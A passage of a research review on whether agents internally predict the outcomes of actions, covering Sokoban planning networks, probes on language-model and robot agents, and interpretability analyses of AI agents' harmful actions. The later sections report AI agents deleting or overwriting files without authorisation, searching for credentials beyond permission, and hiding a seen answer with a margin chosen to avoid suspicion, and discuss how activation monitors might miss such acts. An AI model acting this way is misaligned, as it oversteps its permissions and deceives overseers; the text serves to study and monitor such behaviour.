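The network starts paths at both the box and the target. Kernels that read the board detect boxes and targets a few squares away and switch on path segments that lead out from the box or in toward the target. The drawing leaves out some stray branches, such as those going up and left from the box.

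Both sets of paths then grow one square at a time. The weights for going straight are much larger than those for turning, so a path tends to run straight until something stops it. In the drawing, the path going right from the box soon meets the one growing back from the target, because pushing the box right from b3 puts it on b4, where the agent can start pushing it down.

The path down from the box hits the wall at d2, where the signal from the board is negative. The kernels that extend paths carry negative values as well as positive ones. The negative value therefore travels back from the wall to c2 (marked ×) and then weakens "down" at b2. Taufeeque and colleagues describe this as a form of backtracking.

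At b2, "right" and "down" now compete. The weights between short-term channels for different directions are negative, so an active direction suppresses the others on the same square. "Right" wins because its path has support from both ends, while a negative value has weakened "down".

The agent still has to get into position to push the box. The network copies the box's path into the agent channels, shifted one square to where the agent must stand. For the push to the right, that square is b1. The agent channels have their own extension kernels, which connect a1 to b1. A few other channels pick out the next move, here "down", and spread it across the whole board for the output stage to read.

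During the "Extend" stage, the drawing has an arrow on c2 because the network has followed the downward push one square further, to where the box would end up. The agent never makes this push, so the arrow is close to a predicted outcome of a rejected action. The arrow disappears before the agent moves, so a probe that reads only the final activations before each move could miss it.

### Interfering with single steps

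The path channel paper tested backtracking on a 20-by-20 level in which a path growing back from the target takes a wrong branch and hits a wall. Normally, a negative value spreads back from the wall and weakens the path, and the network finds the right branch. When the researchers made the value at the wall positive, the network planned a route through the wall.

They repeated this in 512 levels, at moments when part of a plan next to a square with a negative value had lost more than half its strength in one step. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in long-term channels, but in only 48.9% in short-term ones. Taufeeque and colleagues attribute the lower figure to short-term channels also receiving negative values for other reasons, including competition between directions. They expect filtering out those cases would raise the figure, but they did not report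 doing so.

To study competition between routes, the researchers used a level with two equally good ones. Both were active at first, and the one with slightly stronger activation suppressed the other within a couple of steps. After the researchers set the weights between the "down" and "right" channels to zero, both routes stayed active.

These experiments are more informative about the mechanism than steering with a probe, because each one changes a particular part of the proposed procedure, and the plan then fails in the way expected if the network uses that procedure.

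### Is this a transition model?

The extension kernels encode the part of Sokoban's transition function that moves a pushed box one square in the direction of the push. Together with the negative signals at walls, they favour paths that a box could follow. In this sense, Taufeeque and colleagues say the kernels represent part of a learned transition model.

A full transition model would also have to determine whether the agent can reach the far side of the box, and where the agent stands after the push. It would have to update the board too, since each push frees one square and blocks another, which may open or close a route for a different box. The paper doesn't identify any place where the network constructs this updated board. After a real move, the network receives the new positions from the game, and kernels that detect the agent and boxes erase the part of the plan the agent has just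 carried out.

This partly settles where the network's predictions are. The rule for how a box moves is in the weights, which are the same for every board, so no probe on the activations could find it. The activations contain only the results of applying that rule to the current board, as paths.

The strength of a path also partly serves as a value estimate. The slides call it "sort of a value function", because stronger paths win and obstacles weaken the paths that lead to them. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a value attached to each competing plan and found none, so they concluded with low confidence that the network did not search by comparing plans. The later work suggests that the network makes the comparison separately on each square, so a probe for the value of a whole plan would not have found it.

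However, path strength is not the same as expected reward. The agent loses 0.1 reward per step in this version of the game, so a shorter route earns more. The researchers gave the network two partly built routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7, each with two squares left to fill in. The network chose the longer one. When the longer route had three squares left and the shorter one still had two, it chose the shorter one. The network seems to choose whichever path connects first, which is usually the shortest because paths grow one square at a time.

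### Larger boards and other networks

The agent trained on 10-by-10 boards, including the outer wall. Its output stage accepts only that size, so for larger boards the researchers replaced it with a small probe that reads the next move from the last layer. The network then solved the 20-by-20 backtracking level but failed on 30-by-30 and 40-by-40 versions. It failed because activations in the path channels became weaker as a path grew, and the plan faded out after 10 to 15 squares.

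This suggested scaling up the weights that update and maintain the hidden state. Multiplying them by 1.2 let the network solve the 40-by-40 level and raised the largest zigzag level it could solve from 15 by 15 to 25 by 25. In the 2024 experiments, extra thinking time had not helped with the larger zigzags. The improvement supports the account of how paths grow, but paths still fade on much larger boards, and with a factor of 1.4 the plan on the 40-by-40 level got stuck in a loop. Scaling other sets of weights worked less well.

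Taufeeque and colleagues examined four more DRC networks, trained from different random starting weights. An automatic method labelled a channel as a path channel if its activations separated future moves from non-moves almost perfectly. It found 28 to 36 path channels per network, compared with 38 labelled by hand in the main one, and every network had both short-term and long-term channels. Because the method selected channels that predict moves, finding them is not strong evidence by itself. The kernels are more informative, because the labelling did not use the weights. All four networks had kernels that extend paths forward and backward, and most showed clear competition between directions.

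In the main network, the competition appeared within the first 1% of training. Between about 10 million and 19 million steps, the weights between directions changed from mutual support to mutual suppression. This fits Bush and colleagues' finding that readable plans mostly develop early.

### What remains unexplained

The account is incomplete even for this one network. Many channels still have no label, and Taufeeque and colleagues can't explain how the network decides when to switch between boxes. The agent sometimes pushes one box part of the way, moves another and then returns to the first, which can save walking. This is a large gap for predicting what the agent will do, because the order of the pushes in Sokoban often decides whether a level can still be solved. Small changes that should not matter, such as moving the agent by one square, can also change which plan the network picks,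 sometimes for the worse.

It is also unclear how much of the procedure depends on the architecture. Growing a path one square at a time suits a DRC network because its activations are laid out like the board. The 24-block network that Bush and colleagues probed has no memory, but it is also convolutional and has the same layout. In one level, its decoded plan again seemed to grow both forward from boxes and backward from targets. This is some evidence that the method doesn't require a recurrent network, but not that it would appear in a network without a board-shaped layout.

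Studies of transformers give some reason to expect that they work differently, though none of these studies used Sokoban. Attention can link distant squares in one step, as the heads in Leela do. *TACIT* (2026) trained a transformer to draw solutions to mazes and found that the start, middle and end of the path appeared at the same time in all 20 samples. That model isn't an agent, and the test tracked the drawing's pixels, so it could have missed a path that grew step by step inside the network. *From Memories to Maps* (2025) studied a transformer agent that learns new tasks from recent experience without changing its weights, and found no signs of model-based planning.

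Even a convolutional network on a grid doesn't have to plan the way the DRC does. The Sokoban project grew out of an earlier experiment, described in the post *a recurrent cnn finds maze paths by filling dead ends*, in which a network solved loop-free mazes. The network filled each dead end back to the nearest junction until only the route between the two endpoints was left, so it never had to extend a path from either end.

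## Do language-model agents encode what an action will do?

Guo and colleagues trained probes on the outcomes of actions that language-model agents rejected in text-based household games, which none of the Sokoban studies did. The probes were almost always right, and the experiment tests for predicted outcomes more directly than any of those on Leela or the Sokoban agents.

### Five facts about the world after a command

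The games come from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The agent receives a goal, such as putting a hot cup in a cabinet, and works toward it by typing commands. After each command, the game returns a line of text describing what happened. Most of the analysis uses Qwen2.5-3B, an open language model with about three billion parameters.

For each test case, Guo and colleagues gave the model the goal, the game history and one candidate command, such as "take cup 1 from cabinet 2". They saved the activations at the command's last token, then ran the command in the simulator to see its effect. They used linear probes on those activations to predict five facts about the resulting situation: whether the agent is holding the object, whether the object is in the place the command names, and whether the object is hot, clean or cool.

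The test covered 1,110 take, put and move commands for the first two facts and 2,102 heat, clean and cool commands for the others, all from games the probes were not trained on. The scores are balanced accuracies, the average of the accuracy on cases where the fact holds and the accuracy on cases where it doesn't. Chance is therefore 50%, even if one answer is much more common.

The hardest cases are those in which the same command had different outcomes at different points in a game. Taking the cup from the cabinet works if the agent is at the cabinet, for example, but not from across the room. On these cases the balanced accuracies were:

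| What the prediction uses | Held | In the named place | Hot | Clean | Cool |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text of the command | 52.6% | 49.5% | 52.5% | 46.6% | 47.3% |
| Words of the goal, history and command | 77.1% | 71.3% | – | – | – |
| Same network with random weights | 65.0% | 68.0% | – | – | – |
| True state before the command, assuming no change | 77.0% | 66.4% | 85.6% | 85.1% | 82.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, not yet trained on the games | 97.7% | 98.4% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 98.6% |

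Word counts from the whole history do better than the network with random weights, but far worse than the trained network. Guo and colleagues also ran a control task of the kind Hewitt and Liang proposed, in which each type of command has a fixed random label. The probes scored only 56.9% and 60.2% on it, so they had little capacity to memorise.

The bottom row shows results for the model as its developers released it. Whatever these probes detect, the model learned it from general text and not from playing ALFWorld.

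### Is the probe reporting the present?

These probes did better than a probe could by reporting only the present state, although the row that assumes no change scores surprisingly well. In the "held" column, assuming no change is wrong on 23% of cases (weighted as in balanced accuracy), which are exactly the cases where the command changed the fact. The probe is wrong on 2.3%, so even if all its errors were on changed cases, it would still be right on 90% of them. The same calculation gives about 92% or more for each of the other four facts.

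The locked-drawer objection, that a probe may only be detecting a precondition, is harder to answer. A cup will be hot after the action if it is already hot or if the agent can heat it. A linear probe could predict this by combining those two facts, even if the network never computed the effect of heating.

"Held" is more informative, because take and put commands change it in opposite directions:

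| Is the agent holding the cup? | Command | Can the agent carry it out? | Holding it afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Take the cup | Yes | Yes |
| No | Take the cup | No | No |
| Yes | Put the cup down | Yes | No |
| Yes | Put the cup down | No | Yes |

As with the key that reverses the lock, no weighted sum of the first three columns gives the right answer in all four rows. If every row was reasonably common in the test, the network must have combined some of these facts itself. But Guo and colleagues don't report how common each row was. If successful put commands were rare, for instance, a weighted sum could still have scored well.

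In *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners*, Emami, Qiang and Graf (2026) probed separately for the preconditions and effects of actions. They trained the nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model to write plans for stacking blocks and for delivering packages by plane. They stopped each plan at a random step and added every possible next action in turn, including the invalid ones, which often made up over 90% of the total. From the middle layers on, linear probes separated valid actions from invalid ones almost perfectly.

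Probes for the state after the action were perfect for whether the robot arm is empty, but inaccurate for which block is on which, and they also scored low for the location of the packages. The success with the arm shows little, since the action's verb gives the answer. Picking up a block fills the arm, and putting it down empties it. Emami and colleagues suggest that the low scores may partly reflect imbalanced labels, because any particular block is rarely on another particular block. Still, the result shows that an action's validity can be easy to read from a network even when the action's effects are not.

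*Before the Choice* (2026), a paper on how to interpret such signals, gives three explanations for a hidden state that reveals options the model didn't take. The network may encode general relations in the environment, it may have worked out the consequences during the computation, or the decoder may have learned to reconstruct them. More than one of these can be true. The controls in the household study make the third unlikely, but they don't distinguish between the first two.

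### The command was already in the prompt

Guo and colleagues supplied the candidate commands themselves, which limits what the result says about how the model chooses.

A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and in a game transcript the text after a command is the game's response. Training therefore encourages the model to predict whether the command succeeded, whoever wrote it. This could explain why a model that had never trained on the games did so well. It doesn't follow that the model predicts the results of different commands before writing one.

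The position of the probe also matters, because activations at one token can affect only later text. When the model plays normally, it writes its command one token at a time, so by the last token it has already chosen the command. If predicted outcomes influence the choice, the model must encode them earlier, for example at the end of the history, and perhaps for several commands at once. A researcher could look for this information by training a probe on activations from before "take the cup" appears in the text to predict what that command would do. The published probes don't cover this case.

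The late position is less of a problem for an overseer. The command hasn't run yet, so a monitor could read the predicted result and stop the agent. The monitor could also insert other commands into the text and compare their predicted results, even if the agent never made such a comparison itself.

### Equal probes, unequal agents

Guo and colleagues ran the probes to support EVOKE, their training method based on the theorem about agents that can pursue many goals. They argue that language models already encode what most commands do, but that ordinary training does little to make them use this information. Ordinary training pairs each position with one goal, so the agent can learn which command usually follows in that context.

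The starting policy had learned to imitate 16,247 steps from successful games. EVOKE trains it further using 767 positions that the policy reached in its own play. At these positions, the researchers posed alternative goals, tried candidate commands in the simulator, and had a larger language model label which commands helped with each goal. They then trained the policy to rank the helpful commands above the others, especially above unhelpful ones it was likely to choose.

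To see whether the result depends on the goal, they built a test from 812 pairs of goals. The two goals in a pair share the same position, history and available commands, but no command helps with both. For example, an agent holding a dirty cup should go to the sink if the goal is a clean cup on the table, but put the cup on the table if any cup will do. A policy that ignores the goal will choose the same command both times and get at least one wrong. A pair counts as correct only if the policy's top-ranked command helps under both goals. Random choice would get 0.3% of pairs right.

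Guo and colleagues also counted habitual errors, in which the policy chooses a command that would have been right for the other goal. The table includes two comparison policies. One was trained for longer on only the original goals, and the other was trained to imitate the helpful commands for all the goals without ranking them against other commands.

| Policy | Probe for "held", same command | Unseen games solved | Goal pairs correct | Habitual errors, share of decisions |
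|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 98.8% | 60.4% | 19.5% | 23.3% |
| Original goals, longer training | – | 85.9% | 24.4% | 13.3% |
| All goals, imitation | 98.3% | 84.3% | 43.6% | 10.7% |
| All goals, ranking (EVOKE) | 98.4% | 91.8% | 46.8% | 6.4% |

The probes do equally well on the starting policy and on EVOKE, although the starting policy solves 60.4% of unseen games and EVOKE solves 91.8%. Guo and colleagues conclude that both policies represent what their actions will do, and that EVOKE makes better use of this information.

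This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect. The probe scores are so close to 100% that they leave little room to detect a difference. They were also measured after the choice of command, so the starting policy may have lacked the information when choosing, rather than having it and failing to use it. Nobody tested whether editing the activations would change the choice.

Better choices between goals also do not explain all of the rise in success. Longer training on the original goals raised success on unseen games by 25 points but hardly helped on the goal pairs. Much of that improvement was in execution, with invalid commands falling from 11.9 per game under the starting policy to 4.2 after the longer training.

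EVOKE beats plain imitation on the goal pairs by 3.2 points (95% confidence interval 0.2 to 6.2), which shows that its choices depend more on the goal. This need not involve predicted outcomes, since a habit with more conditions could have the same effect, such as "if the goal mentions cleaning and the object is in hand, go to the sink." EVOKE also still gets more than half of the pairs wrong.

Emami and colleagues found a similar split. Models trained on random sequences of valid actions with three to five blocks never reached the goal in problems with six to ten blocks, but probes could still identify which actions were valid.

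### A language model in a grid world

Arghal and colleagues' grid-world agent is GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. It receives a small maze drawn in text, writes its reasoning, and then gives one move (up, down, left or right). The plan decoders described earlier had to predict its next ten moves from the activations at three tokens, either just before the reasoning or just after it.

Using activations from after the reasoning, the best decoder got the next move right 66.5% of the time, compared with 41.5% using activations from before it and 25% for guessing. The decoder got the first five moves all correct in at most 7.3% of cases, and the first seven in 3.8%. For these longer sequences, the activations from before the reasoning worked better. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts what the network's activations encode from the wider layout toward the immediate choice.

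Random guessing would get five moves right only 0.1% of the time, but it is a weak baseline. After getting the first move right, the decoder needed only about 65% accuracy on each later move to reach 7.3% (0.415 × 0.65⁴ ≈ 0.07). Routes through a grid often run straight for several squares, so a decoder that found the rough direction of the goal and predicted the same move each time might do about as well. The activations do contain that rough direction, since other probes located the agent and the goal to within two squares on average, even on the largest grids.

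The decoder's score of 66.5% also means that it often failed to find a decision the model had already made. By the end of the reasoning, the model's probability for its chosen move is close to 1. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, found that the same model's preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. The decision may be stored on the reasoning tokens, which the decoder could not access.

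These results concern the agent's own moves and its representation of the current grid. Arghal and colleagues used probes to reconstruct the whole grid from the activations, then worked out the best moves on the reconstruction. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. Some of the agent's mistakes may therefore come from an inaccurate representation of the grid rather than from a wrong prediction about where a move leads. The experiments didn't test for such predictions, though the labels would be easy to get, since each move either shifts the agent one square or, if a wall blocks it, leaves the agent in place.

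The best-known evidence of foresight in language models also concerns a model's own later output. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku writes rhyming couplets. In the example reported in TIME's *How This Tool Could Decode AI’s Inner Mysteries*, the first line ends in "grab it", and the word "rabbit" is already active in the network at the line break. *What's the plan?* (2026) calls this forward planning, and calls choosing the intervening words to lead up to the rhyme "backward planning". The effect seems to depend on model size. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) changed the rhyme by editing activations in Qwen-3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters, but found no backward planning. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found that smaller open models settle on the rhyme only when they write it,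 and notes that the original study found planned words in only about half of its poems. A planned rhyme is like the rook's later move in the chess example, because the model produces it itself, without an environment affecting whether it appears. A probe that finds "rabbit" therefore detects an intention, and doesn't show whether the model can predict what a command will do to a file or a cup.

### Changes in a robot's view

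OpenVLA is a seven-billion-parameter model that controls a robot arm. It takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs a movement. Its developers trained it to imitate recorded demonstrations. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the model's activations contain information about how the scene will change.

A scene on camera has no short list of facts to use as labels, so they used the model's own encoding of the image. Before the main network processes an image, OpenVLA converts each patch of it into a list of numbers called an embedding. Molinari and colleagues averaged these over the whole image to get a single list, e, for each moment t. The probe had to predict how this list would change over the next K steps:

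Δe = e_{t+K} − e_t

With the change as the target, a probe can't score well by copying e_t.

The data came from 400 episodes of simulated tasks in four groups. Molinari and colleagues measured success by R², the share of the variation in the target that a probe accounts for. The best probes on the activations reached 0.09 to 0.18 for one step ahead and 0.52 to 0.67 for thirty steps ahead, depending on the task group. The change over a single step is mostly noise, but over thirty steps the arm moves far enough for a clear change.

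The activation probes did better than probes that read only the present embeddings for every group of tasks and every distance, and in most cases the confidence intervals didn't overlap. In 12 of the 16 combinations, the best probe read both the activations and the embeddings. Conditional probing compares this kind of combined probe with one that reads only the embeddings. An early version of OpenVLA showed no consistent advantage for the activations, so the information seems to develop with training.

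The comparison favors the activations. The researchers reported the best of several probes on each side, and there were more activation probes to choose from because they covered four layers. Averaging is a bigger problem, because an average over the whole image loses much of the detail about where things are, including the position of the gripper relative to an object. The network computes its activations from the separate patches, before any averaging, so the averaged activations may simply keep more detail about the present scene, which a probe could use to predict where the arm is going.

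Even if the probe beat the embeddings in a fair comparison, it might be detecting the robot's planned arm movements rather than their predicted effects. Its target is the change that followed when the robot carried on as it normally would, and over thirty steps that change depends on about thirty movements. To tell which the probe detects, researchers would have to start from the same scene, make the simulated arm do something else, and test whether a probe could predict the different result. Molinari and colleagues propose using their probes to veto dangerous movements. That use would require the same test, because an overseer has to know what the proposed movement will do, not just what usually happens next.

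In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) used a robot model's activations to predict which of two attempts would go better, and were right in about 92% of matched pairs. However, how well an attempt will go is closer to value than to a predicted state. Some developers now explicitly train robot models to predict the future, so there is no doubt that these models contain the information. *Making Future-Predictive Representations Actionable* (2026) reports that the part of such a model that produces the movements still makes only weak use of it.

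## What do internal features show before an AI agent takes a harmful action?

In the household and robot experiments, researchers chose in advance which outcomes to look for, such as whether a cup would be hot. An agent working on a company's software can do harm in too many ways to list in advance, from deleting a colleague's work to publishing a password. Some researchers therefore use methods that first find patterns in the activations and name them afterwards. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has applied these methods to cases where its own agents took destructive actions or broke rules.

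A harmful action is often both forbidden and damaging, and a network could represent either fact without the other. Only a feature for the damage, such as "the files will be gone", would be a predicted outcome in the sense used here, because a feature for "this is forbidden" classifies the action without predicting its result.

### Finding features without labels

A feature is a pattern in a network's activations that tends to appear with one recognisable thing, such as a topic, a tone or a kind of code. A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns a long list of features. It approximates the activations h at one token as a weighted sum:

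h ≈ b + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …

Each d is a fixed direction, a list of numbers as long as h, and b is a constant. Each z measures how active its feature is at this token. Training adjusts the directions until the sum closely matches h, while keeping almost every z at zero. This second requirement makes the autoencoder sparse and pushes each feature toward a narrow meaning.

A sparse autoencoder is trained on activations alone, without the chosen property and labelled examples that a probe requires. A person or a language model then names each feature by reading the passages on which it was most active and describing what they have in common. These names are hypotheses, so a feature called "malware" might respond to the subject of malware, to code that is malware, or to a judgement that some code is harmful. The list of features can also be incomplete, so failing to find one for some outcome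 doesn't show that the network has no information about that outcome.

### Turning activations into sentences

A natural language autoencoder replaces the list of features with a paragraph of text. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train two copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, takes the activations at a single token and writes a description. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and tries to recover the activations. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions from which the reconstructor can do this well. The measure of success is

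share explained = 1 − (average squared error) / (average squared distance from the mean activations)

A reconstructor that always guessed the mean would score 0, and a perfect one 1. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained both copies on summaries of the text before the token, which gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4. Further training raised the score to between 0.6 and 0.8.

This procedure does not require the descriptions to be true. They often get the theme right but the details wrong. For example, the description of a text about a dynasty may name one of its kings whom the text never mentions. Claims that recur across several neighbouring tokens are more reliable.

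The earlier worry about powerful probes applies to predicted outcomes with more force here, because the verbalizer is as large as the model it describes. If the verbalizer writes that some files will be lost, it may have inferred this itself from activations that contain only the delete command.

### What comes before a destructive action

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company released only to selected partners, analyses destructive actions. These are operations that are hard or impossible to reverse and that the agent performs without proper authorisation or against an explicit instruction. Examples include overwriting another developer's work, deleting files the user had not asked it to delete, and changing a live database when the user had only asked for a diagnosis. The analysis used early versions of the model, and Anthropic believes the final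 version takes such actions much less often.

The researchers took real transcripts from the company's internal use of its coding agent, cut them off just before the destructive action, and had the model continue them many times. The model was generally less likely to take the action when it first wrote out some reasoning.

They then steered the model, adding a chosen direction to its activations at every token. They tried many directions from the sparse autoencoder, along with two other kinds. Emotion vectors come from comparing activations on stories whose characters feel different emotions. Persona vectors come from comparing the model's activations on text that models wrote when told to adopt different personalities. Three groups had reliable effects:

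| Direction added | Reasoning before acting | Destructive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Positive emotions, such as "peaceful" and "relaxed" | Less | More |
| Negative emotions, such as frustration and paranoia | More | Fewer |
| Careful personas, such as "perfectionist" and "cautious" | More | Fewer |

The same pattern appeared without steering. In the steps before a destructive action, positive emotion vectors were stronger, and negative emotion and careful persona vectors were weaker, than in the steps before a harmless pause to think in otherwise similar transcripts. The card charts these effects with 95% confidence intervals, but its text doesn't give the number of transcripts used.

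Surprisingly, calm makes an agent more dangerous. Anthropic suggests that positive emotion vectors push the model to act at once, while negative ones push it to stop and think. These vectors seem to control whether the model examines an action, and they carry no information about what the action would do. If the model predicts the damage, it may do so mainly in its written reasoning, which an overseer could read without access to activations. That would fit the protective effect of reasoning, though Anthropic did not test this idea.

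### Features that both promote and inhibit

Features for wrongdoing were often active during these actions. In one session, the model lacked a credential it needed and searched for one in places where it had no permission to look. A feature Anthropic calls "unsafe and risky code" was active on and off throughout, most strongly when the model proposed its most intrusive step.

In this transcript, strengthening and weakening the feature both reduced the forbidden search. When the researchers subtracted the feature's direction, the model never turned to the search and instead worked on the task by ordinary means. When they added a moderate amount of it, the model more often stopped, called the task unsafe and refused.

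In some other settings, a moderate amount of such a feature increased the misconduct, and refusals became dominant only at higher strengths. Anthropic suggests that these features encode both the idea of the act and a negative judgement of it, so a small amount introduces the idea while a large amount triggers refusal. As support, the card reports that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the "unsafe and risky code" feature are all negative and intense, led by "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". These top three have a similarity of 0.13 to the feature, on a scale where identical directions score 1 and unrelated ones score 0. That is weak, although random directions in a space this large would usually score much closer to zero.

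Anthropic charts the results for the credential search, where steering in either direction reduced the behaviour, but not for the settings where a wrongdoing feature promoted it. The evidence for the two findings is therefore unequal.

The double role matters for controlling a model with such features, because suppressing a "wrongdoing" feature might remove either the idea of a bad act or the judgement that was holding the model back. Anthropic also found that a feature's causal effect often changed in the later stages of training, so an adjustment that is safe for one version of a model may not be safe for the next.

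### Forbidden or irreversible?

The card describes seven episodes in which the researchers examined internal features around a questionable act. Three came from a scan that flagged training transcripts in which a feature's peak activation was in the top 1% of a comparison set. Two were typical examples of overaggressive behaviour, and in the other two the model also hid what it had done. Most of the reported features have names that classify the act, such as "policy violation", "security bypass" and "strategic manipulation".

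In one training episode, the model had to delete some files as part of a code change, but a bug left it without a tool for deleting them, so it emptied them instead. The feature that flagged this transcript was "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing". Anthropic reads this as a sign that the model represented its workaround as wrong, but the feature isn't evidence that the model represented what the files would contain afterwards.

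A few findings come closer to showing a prediction. In the credential search, a feature for "security risks and data leaks" was active. It could represent a leak as a possible result of the search, but it could equally represent the topic. In one of the concealment cases, a "point of no return" feature became active once the model had accidentally seen the answer to its task. The event had already happened by then, so this feature represents the present situation.

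The best candidate for a predicted consequence comes later in the same case. The model submitted the answer it had seen, with a wide margin of error to avoid looking suspicious. The verbalizer's description at that point included the idea that giving the exact answer, which the model chose not to do, would arouse suspicion. However, the model had already written that its margin should look "tight but not implausibly tight". The description may paraphrase that text or state the obvious inference from it.

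Anthropic has thus shown that features which classify an act as risky or forbidden are often active when the model commits it, and in at least one case that such a feature affects what the model does. It has not shown a feature that predicts the result. To look for one, researchers would need cases in which permission and damage vary separately, as in this invented example:

| | Files gone afterwards | Files intact afterwards |
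|---|---|---|
| User allowed it | Deleting old logs on request | Listing a folder on request |
| User forbade it | Deleting a colleague's work | Opening a private folder |

A feature for "forbidden" should be active in the bottom row, and a feature for "the files will be gone" in the left column. Destructive actions, as Anthropic defines them, all belong in the bottom left cell, where both features would be active, so they can't be used to tell the two apart. A feature for the word "delete" would also be active in the left column. To rule that out, the test would need deletions that fail, much as the same command had different outcomes in Guo and colleagues' household games.

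A later card suggests that this distinction matters in practice. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports what a natural language autoencoder found in transcripts that the company's monitoring had flagged as concerning. In one group, the model did something it represented as wrong and described it as routine. In another, it took a consequential step that the user had not requested, while its activations represented the user as having approved. A monitor that checks for representations of wrongdoing could miss the second group entirely, but one that checks for predicted damage might still catch it.

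In a third group, the model reasoned at length about whether to take a harmful action, but the descriptions suggested that it had already decided, which is information about its next action. Anthropic doesn't say how many cases were in these groups, reports no steering to confirm them, and doesn't consider them signs of serious misalignment. The card for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, also has a section on white-box analysis. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) covers that section.

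### Reading the risk of the next tool call

Tatsat and Shater (2026) aim more directly at consequences in *Beyond the Black Box*. They trained a probe to predict whether an agent's next tool call will be low, medium or high risk. A tool is an outside function the model can call, such as a search engine or an email program. They ran two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma 3 27B, on recorded agent sessions from an Nvidia dataset. At each step, they averaged the activations over the last 32 tokens before the action and converted them into features with existing sparse autoencoders. They then trained the probe, which is linear, on 1,000 selected features.

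Tatsat and Shater labeled the calls by matching tool names against groups of keywords. This put 920 tools for searching and reading in the low tier, 27 tools for limited writing or creation in the medium tier, and 21 tools for logins and accounts, outgoing messages, and running commands in the high tier. They did not run the calls to check their effects. Every call to a given tool therefore has the same label, whether it deletes an unused test account or a customer's only account.

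The labels also describe the recorded call, which may differ from what the probed model would do. When GPT-OSS-20B chose its own actions on the test sessions, it made no call at 34.2% of the steps that required one.

| | GPT-OSS-20B, accuracy | GPT-OSS-20B, macro F1 | Gemma 3 27B, accuracy | Gemma 3 27B, macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "low" | 88.8% | 0.31 | 86.7% | 0.31 |
| Probe on features | 90.3% | 0.70 | 88.5% | 0.67 |
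| Probe on raw activations | 94.0% | 0.80 | 96.3% | 0.86 |

(The first row follows from the mix of labels in the feature probe's test. The raw-activation probe for GPT-OSS-20B had a slightly different set of test steps.)

Accuracy is misleading here because almost nine in ten calls are low risk. For GPT-OSS-20B, the probe on features classified 891 of 987 steps correctly, only 15 more than always answering "low" would have. The macro F1 scores show that the probe still learned something. It found 49 of the 69 high-risk calls and raised 20 false alarms. The probe on raw activations did better, but Tatsat and Shater prefer features because an auditor can inspect them.

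In Gemma, all five features that the researchers list as representative of this probe concern passwords, logins or accounts. They take this as a sign that the probe uses cues about consequences from the context, not only tool names. But many tools in the high tier are for handling passwords and accounts, so a probe that only detected the subject of the conversation would use the same features. The researchers report no comparison with a probe on the words of the conversation, which could have tested this.

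Tatsat and Shater tested the importance of individual features in a companion probe, which predicts whether the agent needs a tool at all. Setting that probe's ten most important features to zero changed its answer in four of ten steps for GPT-OSS-20B. This changed only the probe's input and left the model running as before, so, as they say, it doesn't show that the features affect the agent's choice.

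The risk probe also transferred poorly to a second collection of tasks, the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where its ratings matched the labels on 46.6% of steps for GPT-OSS-20B and 43.7% for Gemma. In one share-trading session, the probe rated all five steps as high risk, including two that only looked up information about an order and an account. The labels were one high, two medium and two low. A probe that had learned to recognise sensitive subjects would make this mistake, because looking up an order and placing one involve the same subject but have very different effects.

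## Can a probe read whether an agent is going to succeed?

Success is the easiest outcome to label because a researcher only has to let the agent finish and check the result, and most benchmarks check it automatically.

A probe for success is easy to misread because some tasks are much harder than others. If the probe recognises hard tasks, it will correctly predict many failures without any information about how the current attempt is going. Even a probe that tracks the attempt reads a kind of value, an estimate of how likely success is, which doesn't show what the world will look like afterwards.

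### Value in a language model

Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, studied models that mostly solve maths problems. The reward is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the value of a partly written solution s_t is the model's chance of success if it continues from there:

V(s_t) = P(final answer is correct | s_t)

A researcher can estimate a model's chance of success partway through a solution by letting it finish from that point many times. If six of ten completions are correct, the estimate is 0.6. Repeated completions take a lot of computing, so Xu and colleagues used them only for a second probe, described below. They trained the value probe on one solution per problem. Training pushed the probe's output at each token toward its output at the next token, and its last output toward the actual reward.

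They call each number in a layer's activations a neuron. To find the important neurons, they ranked them by the size of the probe's weights on them and removed the lowest-ranked from the probe's input. The probe's performance hardly changed even with about 1% of the neurons left. But the probe is nonlinear, with 1,024 hidden units, so even with fifty inputs it has over 50,000 weights and can do a fair amount of computation itself.

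The usual measure for such probes is the AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so the probabilities could still be badly off. Before the model had written anything, the value neurons averaged an AUC of 0.67 across four models and two benchmarks. Question length alone averaged 0.62, and for one of the four models it beat the neurons on both benchmarks. At this stage, the probe may mostly be detecting how hard the question looks.

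Ablation had a large effect. Xu and colleagues set the top 1% of value neurons in one early layer of a seven-billion-parameter model to zero:

| Benchmark | Type of task | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | Reasoning | 75.2% | 37.0% |
| GSM8K | Reasoning | 93.0% | 52.8% |
| ARC | Reasoning | 82.2% | 66.2% |
| PopQA | Factual recall | 42.6% | 46.2% |
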